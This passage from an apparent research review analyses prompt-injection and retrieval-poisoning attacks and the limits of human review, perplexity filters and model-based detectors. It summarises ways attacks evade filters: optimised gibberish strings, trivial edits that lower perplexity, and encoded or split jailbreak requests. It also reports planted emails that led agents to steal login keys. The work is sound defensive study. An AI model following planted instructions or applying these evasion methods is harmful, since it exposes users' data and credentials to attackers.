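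Kao and colleagues planted only fluent text. A meaningless line would probably have drawn more comments, since readers in Song and colleagues' study objected to gibberish more often. However, none of these studies measured how often readers notice gibberish without being prompted.

### From noticing to acting

Some of the README reviewers noticed awkward wording and suggested better grammar. An agent can still follow a planted instruction after someone corrects its grammar, and the correction may make the instruction easier to follow.

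Gibberish is much less likely than readable text to survive editing. Changing a single token broke most of Cherepanova and Zou's prompts, so an editor who tidies up the string will probably disable it, even without suspecting an attack. An editor asked to make a document clearer also has an obvious reason to delete a meaningless line.

Other readers have good reason to leave strange text alone. A maintainer who takes it for a checksum, for instance, will expect any change to break something. Noticing the text is most likely to stop an attack when the reader's job includes removing bad text, the text hasn't yet taken effect, and deleting something harmless by mistake does little harm. A forum moderator clearing out spam meets all three conditions.

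Reviewers can also miss instructions, however strange they look, by checking only a README and not the documents it links to. Kao and colleagues moved some of the instructions from the README into a separate linked document. The agent followed the link, and most of the planted actions succeeded at least as often as before, though with only seven trials of each.

### How a perplexity threshold works

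Software can check far more text than people can. A perplexity filter flags documents whose perplexity is above a limit. The operator can set the limit using known clean documents, for instance at the perplexity that only 1% of them exceed. The filter should then raise false alarms on about 1% of similar clean documents. The share of attacks it catches depends on how much higher their perplexity is than that of clean documents.

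A short string may not stand out in a long document, because perplexity is an average. Suppose a document has N tokens, of which m are gibberish. Let a be the average surprise of the ordinary tokens and b that of the gibberish, both measured as logarithms. Then, roughly,

log(perplexity) = ((N − m) × a + m × b) / N

Cherepanova and Zou's averages give a log-perplexity of 4.10 for ordinary text and 11.73 for gibberish. At those values, a 20-token gibberish string in a 100-token email raises the email's perplexity from about 60 to about 280, which a filter could easily catch. The same string in a 1,000-token report raises the perplexity only from about 60 to about 70.

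A filter can avoid this dilution by scoring short stretches separately, but long documents are then more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a document has 50 stretches, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 5%.

Harmless text can also be hard to predict. Suppose an invoice number consists of random digits and the model reads them in three-digit tokens. Even a perfect model could give each token a probability of only one in 1,000, so the number would have a perplexity of 1,000. Checksums, tracking codes and encryption keys are similarly hard to predict. Tables list names and figures without the sentences that would help a model predict them, and code contains names that programmers made up. An operator could exempt code and tables from the check, but an attacker could then put the gibberish there.

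### Ten thousand alerts

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million documents, of which ten contain attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks will flag nine or ten of them. If it also flags 1% of clean documents, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 0.1% of its alerts will be real.

In general, if a share p of documents are malicious, and the filter flags a share t of these and a share f of the clean ones, then

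share of alerts that are real = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

At half a minute per alert, the company's staff would spend about 83 hours reviewing alerts that included nine or ten attacks. If the attacks were gibberish and the staff judged text as Song and colleagues' crowdworkers did, they would object to about seven of the attacks and 1,440 of the clean documents. Trained staff who could check where a document came from should do better. But the clean documents that a filter flags are stranger than average, so they are harder to recognize as clean.

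For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one in 105,000 clean documents. The same filter is far more useful where attacks are common. If one in ten documents from a particular sender is malicious, about 91% of the alerts on that sender's documents will be real.

A company can save staff time by letting the filter block everything it flags. Whether this is sensible depends on what the company loses. A search engine can drop 1% of web pages without most users noticing, and developers who filter training data routinely discard much more. But an accounts department that lost 1% of its invoices would soon get complaints from unpaid suppliers.

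### Documents written to be found

Many assistants search the documents they have access to and read only the best matches. An embedding model turns the user's question and each document into a list of numbers, and the system picks the documents whose lists are most similar to the question's.

When an assistant finds documents through a search, an attacker must get the search to return the planted document before the assistant can read it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary planted instructions never reached the top five results on any of 11 standard collections. They then added a short string optimised only to make the search select the document. With a ten-token string, one planted document reached the top five for 94% of questions on average. The attack only required sending text to the embedding model and reading the results, and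 it cost as little as $0.21 per question.

Gibberish can help an attacker's text reach the model, a use that comparisons miss when they assume the model already has the text. The plain-language alternative is to copy the expected question into the document. On a collection of debating arguments, copying put the document in the top five results for only about 20% of questions, compared with about 78% for ten-token gibberish strings. Copying worked much better in a simulated email system, where the document reached the top five every time in four of five tests.

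The most effective emails in that system often used both the string and the copied question. In a test with several cooperating agents running on GPT-4o, emails with both led to the theft of secret login keys in 80% of trials, compared with 56% for emails with only the copied question.

Chang and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 malicious and 100 clean documents from a collection about finance. The malicious documents averaged 154.1 and the clean ones 46.6, but a trivial edit lowered the malicious average to 14.4 without stopping the attack. A perplexity filter with both a lower and an upper limit might catch some of the edited documents, but it would probably also flag legal notices and other standard wording.

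The edited documents had low perplexity but did not look natural. Besides the optimised string, the planted text contained insistent commands in plain English, which would probably have alarmed anyone who opened it. The attack worked because the assistant found and read the email without a person checking it. A filter for suspicious commands might also have caught it, but Chang and colleagues left such filters out of the study.

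*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker might hide a document from a search system. The attacker can edit a public page, as a Wikipedia contributor can, but doesn't know which embedding model the system uses or what people will search for. Adding ten optimised tokens to the page had modest effects. With one search model, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 25 results fell from 35.8% to 28.5%, and with another it hardly changed.

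The added tokens raised the perplexity of every altered document, but most stayed within the normal range for their collection. Each of the four collections had between 50,000 and 62,000 documents. An operator who removed every document above the 100th-highest perplexity among the originals would lose about 0.2% of the clean documents and catch only 2.7% to 11.4% of the altered ones, depending on the collection. No altered document had a higher perplexity than the highest-scoring original.

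Li and colleagues conclude that perplexity detection is ineffective against their attack, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They tested a limit with a very low false-alarm rate, 0.2%, and a less strict limit would catch more altered documents. Altered documents were also at least 17 times as likely as clean ones to exceed the tested limit, so perplexity carries some information, though too little to find a handful of altered pages among a million.

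A site that keeps old versions of its pages could score each edit separately. Ten meaningless tokens would stand out much more in a single edit than at the end of a long article, though many harmless edits, such as corrections to a table or a reference, would stand out too. A human editor checking a list of recent changes would also see the string more easily than someone reading the article from the top. In the example that Li and colleagues print, about 7,000 characters of ordinary text come before the string, so that reader might never reach it.

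### Filters that look for meaning

Some filters check text for harmful content or suspicious commands, regardless of how strange the text is. Kao and colleagues tried several such filters on README files. They asked language models whether each file was safe and ran scanners that match fixed patterns or look for signs of prompt injection.

| Filter | Clean files flagged | Files with a planted instruction flagged | Files linking to a planted instruction flagged |
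|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Prompt-injection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Scanner that looks for code | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Three other language models caught at most 30% of the planted instructions. The code scanner was useless because it raised false alarms on the commands that installation guides normally contain. Perplexity filters also raise false alarms, though for a different reason.

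The best language models caught most of the fluent instructions that all fifteen human reviewers missed. But the researchers asked the models about safety and the people about clarity, so the results don't show that models are better reviewers. People told to look for dangerous instructions might have found many of them.

Filters that depend on meaning may fail on text they can't interpret. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues argue that most defences are built for natural language and don't work against unusual text. In 2025, they tested the built-in safeguards of 14 models using ten harmful requests disguised in four ways.

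| Disguise | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Splitting the request into pieces for the model to reassemble | 52% |
| Encoding the request as letters and digits | 46% |
| Drawing key words as pictures made of characters | 45% |
| Adding a published gibberish suffix | 38% |

These figures overstate the danger because Nguyen and colleagues counted unclear and unrelated replies as successes, including irrelevant answers from some smaller models that couldn't decode the encoded requests. They also didn't send the same requests in plain language or test any separate filters. The results therefore show that safeguards often failed to produce a clear refusal, but not that they did worse on unnatural text than on natural text.

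Only the suffixes were strictly gibberish, and they had the lowest success rate. Even so, suffixes that had been public since 2023 drew some harmful replies from GPT-4 and o3-mini. Nguyen and colleagues propose turning disguised text back into plain language and then passing it to an ordinary detector. That could work for encoded requests, but a gibberish suffix has no plain version to recover, so they suggest a perplexity check for suffixes. They had not yet built or tested either defence.

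An operator can also combine a perplexity filter with one that looks for commands. An attacker then has to get past both, and either filter could catch a document that mixes gibberish with a plain command, as the documents of Chang and colleagues do. But the combination raises more false alarms, since two filters that each flag 1% of clean documents will together flag up to 2%.

### What looking natural is worth to the attacker

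Making text look natural can weaken an attack, as it did for Song and colleagues' triggers. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on who reviews the text. Let s be the chance that the text fools the model, r the share of texts that someone reviews in time, and c the chance that the reviewer stops an attack they see. The attack then succeeds overall with probability

s × (1 − r × c)

In Song and colleagues' tests on negative film reviews, the classifier was wrong 97.1% of the time with a gibberish trigger and 91.4% with a natural-looking one. Readers called 72.0% of the gibberish texts unnatural, compared with 50.5% of the natural-looking ones. These reader percentages can stand in for removal rates if every reader who calls a text unnatural also removes it.

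If nobody checks the text, gibberish works better for the attacker than a natural-looking trigger. If people check all of it, gibberish succeeds about 27% of the time and the natural-looking trigger about 45%. The two succeed equally often when people check about 24% of the texts. For positive reviews, where making the trigger look natural weakened the attack more, that break-even share is about 48%.

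Whether an attacker should use gibberish or natural-looking text depends on the reviewer. Suppose a perplexity filter stops 95% of gibberish and 1% of natural-looking text. On negative reviews, the attacker should switch to natural-looking text once the filter covers about 6% of the traffic. If the reviewer is instead a model that detects only readable commands, a natural-looking command is more likely to be caught than a string with no readable meaning, so the attacker has no reason to switch.

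Review therefore forces some attackers to make their content look natural, but not every attack needs this. The same attacker may need it for one reader and not for another, as with the "military glasses" scam page, which had to look natural to shoppers but not to the automated reviewer.
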